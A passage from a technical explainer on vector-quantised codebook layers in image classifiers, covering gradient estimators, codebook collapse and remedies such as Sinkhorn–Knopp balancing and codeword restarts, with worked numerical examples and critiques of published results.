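The last term is always zero in the forward direction, but in the backward direction it sends the codeword $\nu$ times the task gradient. Their reason for adding it was timing. Under the codebook loss, a codeword moves towards where its activation vectors were before the latest update, so it is always one step behind. The backbone is about to move those vectors against the task gradient, and giving the codeword the same gradient lets it anticipate the move. (The update rule in the paper adds the gradient where descent requires subtracting it, but the accompanying code has the right sign.)

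This change alone raised accuracy from 47.2% to 49.2% in AlexNet, from 64.1% to 66.0% in ResNet18 and from 48.6% to 51.3% in a small vision transformer. The gains are consistent but modest, and each compares two single figures with no measure of variation between runs. They also don't show whether the codewords improved by separating classes better or by keeping up with the backbone. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, which deals with image generation, recommends gradually lowering the learning rate to reduce the same delay.

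### Moving averages instead of a codebook loss

Many implementations drop the codebook loss and compute each codeword as a running average of its activation vectors. Van den Oord and colleagues describe this option in an appendix, although they did not use it in their experiments. For every codeword, the layer stores a running count $N$ and a running sum $m$. After each batch of images, it carries out four steps:

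1. Assign every activation vector in the batch to its nearest codeword.
2. Count the $n$ vectors assigned to the codeword and update the running count: $N \leftarrow \gamma N + (1 - \gamma)\, n$.
3. Add up those vectors and update the running sum: $m \leftarrow \gamma m + (1 - \gamma) \sum z$.
4. Set the codeword to $m / N$.

The decay $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and van den Oord and colleagues recommend 0.99. Suppose codeword (1, 0) has $N = 1$ and $m = (1, 0)$, and the batch assigns it the single vector (1, 0.9). With this decay, the count stays at 1 and the sum becomes (1, 0.009), so the codeword moves to (1, 0.009). If the next 99 batches each assigned it the same vector, it would reach about (1, 0.57).

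With $\gamma = 0$, the codeword would jump to the mean of its assigned vectors in the current batch, which is the k-means update applied to that batch. Proper k-means averages over the whole dataset, but this is impractical here because old activation vectors go out of date as the backbone changes. The moving average is a compromise that gives recent batches more weight. Unlike the fixed data points in k-means, the activation vectors move as the backbone trains, partly towards the codewords.

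The codebook loss produces nearly the same update. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the codeword to $(1 - 2\eta)\, e + 2\eta z$, which is a moving average, with a decay of 0.8 in the worked step. Huh and colleagues point out this equivalence and say that most of the literature overlooks it. The equivalence is exact only for plain gradient descent and a constant number of assigned vectors. When the number varies, the running count changes the weight of each batch.

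Neither method gives the codewords a gradient from the classification loss or moves a codeword that receives no activation vectors. The moving average shrinks such a codeword's $N$ and $m$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Unused codewords can therefore stay unused, which is one cause of codebook collapse.

### Training the codebook or the backbone alone

If the backbone is fixed, no layer before the codebook needs a gradient, so the straight-through estimator is unnecessary. Janusz and colleagues train their image classifier this way. They run images through a pretrained backbone, assign the activation vectors to codewords, and minimise the codebook loss alone, without class labels. They then freeze the codebook as well and train a new head with cross-entropy, using the soft weights described in the previous section.

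The first stage is close to k-means, but it selects codewords by cosine similarity and moves them by Euclidean distance. In the three-codeword example, cosine similarity assigns $z = (1, 0.9)$ to the distant codeword (3, 3), and a step with learning rate 0.1 moves that codeword to (2.6, 2.58). Ordinary k-means never increases its error, because each assignment picks the nearest codeword. Assignment by cosine similarity can pick a codeword farther away than the previous one, so the error can increase.

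A fixed backbone keeps the activation vectors stable and training takes little compute, but it cannot separate classes that the codebook has merged. In the cat and dog example, the values would stay at 10 and 11, and only a larger codebook could keep them apart. Tamkin and colleagues trained codebooks in a fixed language model and got significantly worse results than when they trained the whole network. However, they had codebooks throughout the network, so the later layers received quantised inputs that they had not been trained on. Janusz and colleagues use only one codebook and train a new head for it.

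The straight-through estimator is still necessary if a trainable part sits between the fixed network and the codebook. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) passes hidden states from a fixed language model through a small trainable encoder before quantising them. It trains this encoder with the straight-through estimator, updates the codewords with a moving average ($\gamma = 0.99$), and uses a commitment loss with $\beta = 0.25$. The first loss term measures how well a decoder recovers the original hidden states.

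In one version of their classifier, Suzuki and colleagues instead draw the codewords at random from a normal distribution and never update them, so the backbone has to produce activation vectors that suit the codewords. They wanted to keep the distances between codewords constant, which they expected would make the codewords easier to interpret and compare. However, they say this increases the distance between activation vectors and codewords, which they believe disrupts the gradient to the earlier layers. They report that adding a penalty on abrupt changes in the assignment scores recovered some accuracy.

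### Why the copied gradient is biased

A large quantisation error matters because the straight-through estimator computes the gradient at the codeword but applies it to the activation vector, where the gradient may be different. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the layer's output and a target at (1, 0.4), rather than a classification loss. At the codeword (1, 0), the gradient is $(0, -0.4)$, so gradient descent would raise the second channel, whereas at the activation vector $z = (1, 0.9)$ the gradient would be $(0, 0.5)$, which would lower it. Because the straight-through estimator applies the codeword's gradient to $z$, it pushes $z$ further from the target.

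If the codewords stayed fixed, this push would at first leave the output at (1, 0) and the loss at 0.08. Once the second channel exceeded 1, the output would jump to (0, 1), and the loss would rise to 0.68. In normal training, the codeword follows the activation vector past the target, the gradient reverses, and both vectors overshoot again in the other direction. Huh and colleagues show this in a small simulation with one codeword and a fixed target, where the standard method follows a large spiral.

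One measure of the problem is the gradient gap, the difference between the backbone's gradients with and without quantisation. The gap is zero when the quantisation error is zero, and if the rest of the network is smooth, it grows at most in proportion to that error. But a small gap is not always a good sign. When the codebook has collapsed to a few codewords, the backbone easily learns to produce vectors close to them, so the gap disappears even though most of the information has been lost.

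To reduce the gap, Huh and colleagues alternate between two updates. The first brings the codewords and activation vectors closer together, and the second trains the network on the task. Alternating one update of each kind raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points in AlexNet, 3.4 in ResNet18 and 4.5 in the vision transformer. When both updates are combined in a single pass, the method is only about 5% slower than standard training.

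Removing the bias entirely may not help, though. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, tried two ways of giving the encoder the gradient at the activation vector instead of the codeword. One corrects the copied gradient using the curvature of the loss:

$$\nabla L(z) \approx \nabla L(q) + H\,(z - q),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $q$. In the example with the target, $H$ is the identity matrix, and the formula gives $(0, -0.4) + (0, 0.9) = (0, 0.5)$, the exact gradient at $z$. The other method runs the network a second time without quantisation and uses the gradient from that run. Both performed poorly at image reconstruction. Fifty and colleagues suggest that the encoder was then learning to serve a decoder that receives continuous vectors, while the real decoder received codewords.

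This result shows that the gradient gap is a limited guide to the quality of training. Huh and colleagues narrowed the gap by reducing the quantisation error, which also preserves more information for the head. Fifty and colleagues removed the gap without reducing the error and saw no benefit. The same may hold for classifiers, but neither paper tests exact gradients on them. The straight-through estimator works well enough in practice to remain the default, and *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* describes it as biased but effective.

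### Other ways to get a gradient

According to *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025), a method must approximate either the backward pass, by replacing the missing derivative, or the forward pass, by softening the quantisation. The table applies several methods to the worked example. It assumes the same classification gradient of $(0.2, -0.4)$ at the layer's output for every method and leaves out the codebook and commitment losses.

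| Method | Gradient at $z$ | Gradient at codeword (1, 0) | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | (0.2, −0.4) | None | Image classification, reconstruction and other tasks |
| Soft assignment, σ = 1 | (0.30, −0.30) | (0.11, 0.05) | Image compression |
| Gumbel-softmax | Varies at random | Varies at random | Image reconstruction |
| Rotation trick | (0.31, −0.12) | None | Image reconstruction |
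| DiVeQ, without noise | (0.2, 0) | (0, −0.4) | Image compression and generation, speech coding |
| GRIT-VQ, square-root radius | (0.2, −0.2) | (0, −0.2) | Image reconstruction and generation, recommendation |

**Soft-to-hard annealing** gradually raises the sharpness $\sigma$ of a soft assignment, but the gradient changes with $\sigma$. In the example, it is $(0.30, -0.30)$ for $\sigma = 1$, $(1.26, -1.26)$ for $\sigma = 10$, and practically zero for $\sigma = 100$. As the weights approach hard assignment, the gradient approaches zero except near a boundary. The schedule must therefore give the network time to learn before the gradient disappears.

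**Gumbel-softmax** adds random noise to the logarithm of each codeword's probability before applying a softmax:

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of codeword $k$, $g_k$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature, with lower values making the weights sharper. A common version passes on only the codeword with the largest weight but computes the gradient from the soft weights. If the first two codewords had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, as when $\sigma = 1$, the layer would select them in about 55% and 45% of training steps. The same image can therefore produce different index maps during training, although the layer usually omits the noise after training.

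Van den Oord and colleagues note that lowering the Gumbel-softmax temperature removes the bias in the gradients but makes them vary more. Huh and colleagues trained classifiers too, but they compared Gumbel-softmax with a standard VQ-VAE only on reconstruction. Gumbel-softmax had a higher squared error on CIFAR-10 (0.00616 compared with 0.00565) and a lower one on a set of celebrity faces (0.00734 compared with 0.01002).

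**The rotation trick** by Fifty and colleagues treats quantisation as a rotation and rescaling of the activation vector:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}\, R\right] z ,$$

where $R$ is the rotation that turns $z$ to the direction of $q$. The output is still exactly the codeword. In the backward direction, the gradient undergoes the reverse rotation and the same rescaling, so its angle to $z$ equals its original angle to $q$. In the example, $z$ lies 42 degrees from its codeword and is longer by a factor of 1.35. The method turns the gradient by 42 degrees and shortens it by the same factor, giving $(0.31, -0.12)$.

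Under the straight-through estimator, two activation vectors with the same codeword and the same gradient at the output always receive the same update. The rotation trick gives them different updates depending on where they lie in the cell. This could matter in the running classifier, whose head sends the same classification gradient to all 64 positions, but Fifty and colleagues tested the method on VQ-VAEs rather than classifiers. In one of their 11 training setups, it improved a standard score for reconstructed ImageNet images from 5.0 to 1.1. The codewords still receive no task gradient, so they continue to follow the density of the activations.

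**DiVeQ**, by Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2025), in *DiVeQ*, does send the task gradient to the codewords. It writes the output as the activation vector plus a step of the right length in the right direction:

$$\text{output} = z + \lVert q - z \rVert \cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{q - z}{\lVert q - z \rVert}\right].$$

The formula treats the direction as a constant, but the length depends on both $z$ and $q$, so both receive a gradient. The part of the output gradient along the line between $z$ and $q$ goes to the codeword, and the part at right angles to this line goes to the activation vector. In the example the line is vertical, so the codeword receives $(0, -0.4)$ and the activation vector receives $(0.2, 0)$. Training requires no codebook or commitment loss.

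During training, the full method adds a little random noise to the direction. An earlier method by two of the same researchers used a completely random direction. In two dimensions, its output was further from the activation vector's true codeword than the activation vector was in about two thirds of cases, and this proportion approaches one as the number of channels grows. A variant called SF-DiVeQ assigns activation vectors to points on the lines connecting successive codewords. This reduces the quantisation error, but the output can be any point on those lines, so the layer no longer has the finite list of states that makes it attractive for explaining a classifier.

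**GRIT-VQ**, by You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization*, generalises the same idea. It replaces the length $\lVert q - z \rVert$ with an adjustable function $r$, called the radius:

$$\text{output} = z + r \cdot \mathrm{sg}\!\left[\frac{q - z}{r}\right].$$

If $r$ is the distance itself, this is DiVeQ without noise. If $r$ is the square root of the distance, the codeword and the activation vector each receive half of the gradient along the line. A constant $r$ would give the straight-through estimator, although You and colleagues describe that estimator as implicitly using the distance. The method also computes all codewords from shared parameters, so each update can also move unused codewords.

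In a classifier, DiVeQ and GRIT-VQ could address the main weakness of the standard scheme, because both let the classification loss move the codewords directly. However, the loss can move a codeword only along the line between it and each activation vector. It is unknown whether this would place codewords where they help separate classes, because the published tests of both methods cover reconstruction, generation, speech and recommendation.

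## Why do many codewords go unused, and how is that prevented?

Codewords that receive no activation vectors usually don't move in training, so they tend to stay unused while the backbone keeps changing. This can lead to codebook collapse, where a few codewords receive nearly all assignments. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (September 2026) still describes collapse as a longstanding problem that can be especially severe in large codebooks.

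### How codewords drop out

Suppose the activation vectors have one channel, with values spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.5, and the codewords lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each codeword receives a quarter of the vectors. A large update to the backbone then raises every value by 5, so the vectors now lie between 5.5 and 9.5, and the codeword at 4 is the nearest to all of them. The codebook loss gradually moves it to their mean, 7.5, while the other three stay at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary between the codewords at 3 and 7.5 is at 5.25, below every activation vector, so the other three will remain unused unless the backbone happens to move some vectors back towards them.

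Huh and colleagues observed this drift in an image classifier. They put 1,024 codewords about halfway through a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and set their starting positions with k-means so that every codeword was in use. After one training step, fewer than half of the codewords were active, and the share approached 1% within the first 16 steps. Starting with a low learning rate, which gives the codewords time to follow the backbone, improved codebook use. Their vision transformer collapsed without the low starting rate.

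The commitment loss can make an early imbalance permanent. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Local Pitfalls in Vector Quantization via Optimal Transport*, point out that this loss moves an activation vector straight towards its codeword. Voronoi cells are convex, so a small step in that direction cannot take the vector into another cell. Their argument assumes the codewords move slowly, and it leaves out the gradient from the head, which can push a vector across a boundary.

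Collapse also makes part of the training loss easier to minimise. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) note in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* that a trainable network can reduce the k-means error to zero by producing the same vector for every input. The classification loss prevents this extreme, because the head would receive the same input for every image. However, a handful of codewords may be enough to tell the classes apart, and the classification loss does not directly encourage the network to use the rest.

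### Measuring codebook use

The simplest measure is the usage rate, the share of codewords that receive at least one activation vector in a given set of images. This rate depends on the size of the set, since a rare codeword may be missing from one batch and appear in the next.

Assignment entropy also takes into account how evenly the layer uses the codewords. If $p_k$ is the share of assignments that codeword $k$ receives, the entropy is

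$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

The entropy $H$ of the codewords' usage shares is zero when all assignments go to one codeword, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ codewords are used equally. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the number of equally used codewords that would give the same entropy. This is called the effective number of codewords, or perplexity. Some papers measure entropy in bits and compute $2^H$, which gives the same number. The table compares three ways of using a codebook of 256 codewords.

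| Distribution of assignments | Usage rate | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 codewords equally | 100% | 5.545 | 256 |
| Ten codewords equally, the rest never | 3.9% | 2.303 | 10 |
| One codeword 74.5%, the others 0.1% each | 100% | 1.981 | 7.2 |

In the last row, the usage rate is 100% even though the codebook has nearly collapsed. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives a similar example and recommends reporting usage and evenness together. Evenness alone is also incomplete, because an effective number of 10 can mean that ten codewords are used and 246 are not, or that all 256 are used to some extent.

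Collapse leaves fewer codewords to inspect but makes each one harder to interpret. If a layer has an effective number of ten codewords, a typical codeword covers about a tenth of all positions in all images. The regions assigned to it may include grass, fur and car windows. The head receives the same vector for all of them, so nobody can tell from the codeword's index which kind of region contributed to a prediction.

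### Equal shares by the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm

Suzuki and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in the running example's network. They trained it from scratch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 256 images. Each batch supplied 16,384 activation vectors, an average of 64 per codeword.

The random codewords stay fixed throughout training. A batch normalisation step just before the layer rescales each channel across the batch, which keeps the activation vectors in a similar range. If every codeword has 128 independent values with a variance of one, any two codewords lie about 16 units apart, and most pairs are within two units of that figure. This spacing prevents near-duplicates, which could let a balancing method split one visual feature between two codewords and achieve equal use without adding a useful distinction.

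To balance the assignments, Suzuki and colleagues adapted a method that Asano and colleagues had used to sort unlabelled images into equally large groups. It treats the assignment as a transport problem: deliver every vector to a codeword at the lowest total cost, with the same number of deliveries to each codeword. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds an approximate solution. For $N$ activation vectors and $K$ codewords, it works as follows:

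1. Compute a score $\exp(-\lambda \lVert z_i - e_k \rVert^2)$ for every pair of activation vector and codeword. The positive number $\lambda$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance.
2. For each codeword, multiply all its scores by one factor, $\alpha_k$, so that they add up to $N/K$.
3. For each activation vector, multiply all its scores by one factor, $\beta_i$, so that they add up to one.
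4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Each step disturbs the totals set by the other, but the disturbance shrinks with every round.
5. Assign each activation vector to the codeword with the largest resulting weight.

For example, a layer with $\lambda = 0.1$ might have four one-channel activation vectors and two codewords, A at 0 and B at 5. All four vectors are closer to A, so the nearest-codeword rule would leave B unused. Equal use requires each codeword to have a total weight of two.

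| Activation vector | Score for A | Score for B | Weight of B after one round | Final weight of B | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.27 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.62 | B |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 | B |

The scores for A add up to 3.44 and those for B to 0.91. Step 2 therefore multiplies A's scores by 0.58 and B's by 2.19 to compensate for B's unfavourable position. The algorithm gives B the two vectors whose error increases least when they are assigned to it. This raises the total squared error from 6.5 to 21.5.

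In a layer with trainable codewords, the codebook loss would then move B towards 1.75, the mean of its two vectors, and B would soon be their nearest codeword. In the network of Suzuki and colleagues, B would stay at 5, and the backbone would have to move the activation vectors instead. Zhang and colleagues use the algorithm with trainable codewords for image reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, a standard VQ-VAE used only one of its 1,024 codewords (0.10%), while their version used all of them. They found that five rounds of the algorithm were enough. They rescaled the distances first because large distances make the exponentials too small for the computer to represent.

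### Running averages and the gradient penalty

Asano and colleagues balanced the assignments over their whole dataset, but a codebook layer has to choose codewords for each batch as it arrives. Suzuki and colleagues therefore keep running averages of the factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with 99.9% of each average coming from earlier batches. This should allow a batch with many aeroplanes to use the codewords for sky more often than average, as long as use of the codewords evens out over time.

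Averaging makes sense for $\alpha$, which belongs to a codeword and measures how much of a boost that codeword needs. It makes less sense for $\beta$, which belongs to a single activation vector. The next batch contains different images, so the printed formulas average the factors of unrelated vectors. Over many batches, the averages for different images should become nearly equal, and the method would then nearly amount to performing step 2 once with equal weights for all images. In the example above, one round already gives the right assignments, but its total weights are 2.15 and 1.85 instead of 2 and 2. This might explain part of the remaining imbalance in the reported results.

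The last component is a gradient penalty, adapted from a method for recognising images unlike the training data. It starts from a measure of how close an activation vector is to the codebook as a whole:

$$C(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - e_k \rVert^2}{2K\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the distance over which a codeword counts as close. The penalty in the original method is $(\lVert \nabla C \rVert^2 - 1)^2$, which discourages slopes that are much steeper or flatter than one. Its purpose is to offset the effects of the larger quantisation error that comes with fixed codewords and balanced assignments.

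### What the experiment found

The table lists the paper's results on the CIFAR-10 test images. The first quantised network appears to combine the codebook layer with fixed random codewords, and the next two add one component each. The paper does not give the unit of entropy, so natural logarithms are assumed in the last column.

| Network | Accuracy | Entropy | Effective number of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
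| No codebook layer | 94.55% | – | – |
| Fixed random codebook | 92.46% | 2.280 | 10 |
| With Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing | 92.83% | 5.316 | 204 |
| With balancing and gradient penalty | 93.06% | 5.311 | 203 |

Balancing raised the effective number of codewords about twentyfold if the entropy is in nats, or about eightfold, from roughly 5 to 40, if it is in bits.

Every quantised network in the table loses between 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points of accuracy, although Suzuki and colleagues write in their introduction that vector quantisation can improve interpretability without reducing accuracy. The best quantised network makes 694 errors on the 10,000 test images, 27% more than the 545 made without the layer.

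The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs. If the accuracies are independent, the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 0.35 points from the limited number of test images alone. The loss of 1.5 points is more than four times that. The gains of 0.37 points from balancing and 0.23 points from the penalty could be due to chance, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

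The table also appears to have no row for an ordinary codebook with trainable codewords, so it cannot show how much the complete method improves on the standard one, although the paper describes the method's assignments as more uniform than those of normal vector quantisation. If the first quantised network did use fixed codewords, its collapse must have come from the backbone learning to produce activation vectors near only a few codewords, not from codewords that stopped moving.

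The reported entropy of 2.280 is close to the 2.303 that ten equally used codewords would give, and CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes. The backbone may have learned to produce one codeword per class, which would explain why the others went unused. The codeword at each position would then mostly repeat the prediction and carry little information about the visual evidence for it. This is only a guess, because Suzuki and colleagues do not report which codewords occurred with which classes.

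Another problem is that the layer uses Sinkhorn–Knopp to choose codewords during training but picks the nearest codeword in testing. In the four-vector example, the values 1.5 and 2 would receive codeword B in training and A afterwards. The mismatch disappears if the backbone learns to place each vector closest to the codeword that Sinkhorn–Knopp assigns it, but the paper doesn't report how often the two rules agree, or which rule produced the entropy figures. Fine-tuning without Sinkhorn–Knopp would be a simple way to remove the mismatch. Suzuki and colleagues say this gives comparable or better accuracy with little loss of balance, but they give no figures.

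To test interpretability, Suzuki and colleagues froze the classifier and trained a decoder to rebuild the images from the codewords. The reconstruction error was 0.1862 with balancing and the gradient penalty, and 0.2733 with what the paper calls plain VQ. They take the lower error as evidence that the codewords are more interpretable. A simpler explanation is that balancing lets more information through. Given the entropies in the table, the 64 positions can carry at most about 210 bits per image in the first quantised network and 490 in the last. The extra information would help a decoder even if no person could say what any codeword meant. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show which image regions correspond to which codewords.

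### Choosing the starting positions

Another approach is to place the initial codewords near the activation vectors. Huh and colleagues point out that random starting positions suit many networks poorly. For example, if a non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero, codewords with strongly negative values lie far from every activation vector. The usual alternative is to run some images through the untrained backbone, cluster the resulting vectors with k-means and use the cluster centres as the first codewords. In Huh and colleagues' ResNet18, this raised the share of active codewords from 6.8% to 81.4% and accuracy from 59.3% to 67.0%.

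Codewords that are well placed at initialisation may not stay that way, because the activation vectors soon move. *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization* (2024) reports that k-means initialisation can lead to collapse when the encoder is untrained. In the synthetic experiments of *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025), codebooks trained by gradients and by moving averages both depended heavily on starting close to the distribution of the vectors. The paper proposes an extra loss that keeps the distributions of codewords and vectors similar throughout training.

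Yu and colleagues spread the initial codewords more widely in their work on language models. They take the encoder output farthest from the mean as the first codeword, then repeatedly add the output whose nearest existing codeword is farthest away. To test this, they removed the direction associated with the assigned codeword from a model's hidden state and counted how many predictions changed. For one model classifying film reviews, 45.6% of predictions changed with this initialisation and 29.3% with random codewords. This initialisation did better in three of four settings, but the test measures whether codewords matter to predictions, not how much of the codebook is used. The method also favours outliers, which may represent unusual inputs rather than common features.

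Making codewords orthogonal is another way to keep them apart. With 128 channels, at most 128 vectors can be mutually orthogonal, so a codebook of 256 cannot be fully orthogonal. Orthogonal codewords would also be only slightly better separated than random ones, since random vectors in 128 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically within 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. Neither the orthogonal nor the random method places codewords near the activation vectors.

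### Restarting unused codewords

A layer can bring codewords back into use after they drop out. Huh and colleagues replaced any codeword that had gone unused for 20 training steps with a randomly chosen activation vector. They compared this with two other remedies in the same ResNet18.

| Remedy | Active codewords, k-means start | Accuracy | Active codewords, random start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
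| None | 81.4% | 67.0% | 6.8% | 59.3% |
| Choosing codewords at random, with nearer ones more likely | 87.8% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| Running k-means again every epoch | 99.2% | 63.7% | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| Replacing unused codewords | 99.8% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 68.6% |

Replacement gave the best accuracy and made the starting positions much less important. It leaves active codewords alone, so the head can continue to rely on them. Repeated k-means also kept nearly all codewords active, but it resets the entire codebook each time, and the rest of the network has to readjust. With a k-means start, its final accuracy was lower than with no remedy. (The paper adds higher figures in brackets for this method, 67.4% and 68.6%, without explaining them. They may be the best results during training.)

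These results come from an image classifier, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The main comparison in the same paper gives 64.1% for what seems to be the same k-means baseline, 2.9 points below the figure in the table. Replacement improves accuracy by 2.3 points in one comparison and 4.0 in the other. The 81.4% of active codewords is also hard to reconcile with the early fall to about 1%, unless the two figures were measured over different numbers of images or many codewords came back into use later.

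Yu and colleagues use a more cautious rule. A codeword becomes eligible for a restart after 100 consecutive steps without an assignment. At most two codewords restart per step, and they move to the encoder outputs with the largest quantisation error, where a new codeword can help most. In their test of removing a codeword's direction, restarts raised the share of changed predictions from 83.4% to 87.9% for one news classifier. A restart also gives a codeword number a new meaning, so people have to wait until restarts have stopped before labelling the codewords.

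### Moving the whole codebook together

Some methods let unused codewords follow the backbone. Huh and colleagues write every codeword as

$$e_k = m + s \odot u_k ,$$

where $u_k$ belongs to one codeword, the mean $m$ and scale $s$ are shared by all, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors channel by channel. When training updates $m$ or $s$ because of the active codewords, the unused ones move too. In the earlier example, raising $m$ by 5 would move the codewords from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 6, 7, 8 and 9, and each would again receive a quarter of the vectors. This change alone raised the effective number in ResNet18 from 32.4 to 300.0 and accuracy from 64.1% to 70.4%. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the effective number rose from 11.2 to 648.1 and accuracy from 47.2% to 55.7%.

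A shared mean and scale can shift and stretch the codebook but cannot follow more complicated changes. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how the encoder has drifted and move unselected codewords accordingly. They report nearly complete codebook use when reconstructing photographs of faces.

*Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, a 2025 paper on image generation, passes the entire codebook through a small transformer during training. The transformer compresses groups of codewords, mixes information between the groups and expands them back to the original size, so a gradient for one codeword can affect all the others. After training, the layer keeps only the resulting codewords, so the transformer adds no computation when the network is in use. The method used every codeword even in a codebook of about 262,000.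 A single linear layer in place of the transformer reached full use with 16,000 codewords, but usage fell sharply when the learning rate decreased.

A codebook of 262,000 codewords would leave most of them unused in each step even if all were equally likely to be chosen. A batch of 128 images with 16×16 positions contains only 32,768 activation vectors, so about 88% of the codewords would receive none. The classifier of Suzuki and colleagues has 64 vectors per codeword, so it should almost never leave a codeword unused by chance. Methods for very large codebooks may therefore solve a problem that small classifiers don't have. Their tests also measure image reconstruction and generation, which can improve with each additional distinction between codewords, whereas classification may not.

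### Is equal use desirable?

There is a good information-theoretic argument for equal use. The information that a codeword number carries about its activation vector is

$$I = H(k) - H(k \mid z),$$

where $H(k)$ is the assignment entropy and $H(k \mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the codeword once the vector is known. With hard assignment the second term is zero, so the information is greatest when all codewords have equal shares. Asano and colleagues use this reasoning to justify equal groups. But the formula counts every distinction between activation vectors, whether or not it matters for the class or makes sense to a person.

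Because some visual features are much more common than others, using all codewords equally can spread common features over many codewords and bring back the problem of unrelated things sharing one. Suppose 30% of all positions show plain background. With equal shares, 77 of 256 codewords would have to represent background, probably by dividing it according to minor differences in brightness or texture. A distinctive feature, such as a bird's beak, might occur at only 0.1% of positions, but each codeword must cover 0.39%. Even if one codeword received every beak, about three quarters of its assignments would have to be something else.

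*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found a related problem in networks that learn from unlabelled images. Many common training methods favour groups of equal size, and they need equally common classes to learn features that distinguish them. On unbalanced data, a preference for a few large groups and many small ones worked better. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, but the features within its images need not be.

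The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm can also produce unequal shares, because step 2 can scale each codeword's scores to any chosen total, as long as the totals add up to $N$. However, someone would have to choose suitable shares in advance. Restarts avoid this choice by bringing unused codewords back into use and letting the data determine the other shares. In Huh and colleagues' ResNet18, replacement gave an effective number of only 334.5 out of 1,024, although nearly every codeword was active in their other comparison. The shared mean and scale gave a slightly lower effective number, 300.0, but higher accuracy, 70.4% compared with 68.1%. Huh and colleagues warn that a high effective number can simply mean that the codebook has more codewords than the task needs.

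## Where is the codebook inserted, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The number of codewords a classifier needs depends on how much of the network comes after the codebook. Codewords near the input have to preserve edges and textures for later layers to combine, while those just before the head only have to preserve what separates the classes. Designers also decide whether to train the backbone together with the codebook, and whether the prediction passes through the codewords. If the prediction bypasses them, the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much quantisation reduces accuracy.

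### Early and late positions

In the running example, a codebook of 256 codewords reduces the feature map from 262,144 bits to 512. Suzuki and colleagues put their layer at the last of the network's three resolutions. The table shows how many bits the same 256 codewords would allow at each resolution.

| Feature map | Positions | Bits at 32 per value | Bits in the index map | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
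| 32×32×32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 8,192 | 128-fold |
| 16×16×64 | 256 | 524,288 | 2,048 | 256-fold |
| 8×8×128 | 64 | 262,144 | 512 | 512-fold |

The last column overstates the loss. The backbone computes the feature map from the image, so the map cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The late index map is 48 times smaller, and the earliest is only three times smaller.

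Average pooling tightens the restriction further by discarding the order of the codewords, which leaves the linear layer with only the count of each one. There are fewer than $2^{227}$ ways to distribute 64 positions among 256 codewords, so at most 227 of the 512 bits can influence the class scores.

An early codebook preserves more information, but understanding its codewords explains less of the computation. Someone who understood all 1,024 codewords in the earliest index map would still have to work out what two thirds of the network's convolutional layers do with them. After a late codebook, only an average and a weighted sum remain, but a late codeword may depend on a large part of the image, which makes it harder to say what the codeword responds to.

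Huh and colleagues trained classifiers with hard codebooks at different depths. In ResNet18, the codebook layer follows the second of four stages, where a 224-pixel image gives a 28×28 grid of positions. In AlexNet, it sits between the convolutional and fully connected layers, where the grid is 6×6. Each position selects one of 1,024 codewords, which carries 10 bits, so the layer can pass at most 7,840 bits per image in ResNet18 and 360 in AlexNet. With all the paper's training improvements combined, ResNet18 reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet100 and AlexNet reached 57.9%. These figures don't isolate the effect of position, because ResNet18 is the stronger network even without a codebook. The paper's table of classification results also omits the unquantised networks, so it doesn't show how much the layer lowers accuracy.

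Depth affects training as well. Huh and colleagues report that reducing the image size from 256 to 128 pixels lowers performance by more than 20%. They explain this by the number of activation vectors in a batch: with fewer vectors, each codeword has fewer chances to be selected and updated. Smaller images also contain less detail, which could account for part of the drop. If the explanation is right, a late codebook is harder to train than an early one of the same size, because every 2×2 pooling step divides the number of positions by four. (The formula in the paper divides it by two for each step, which understates the effect.)

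### How few bits a classifier can manage with

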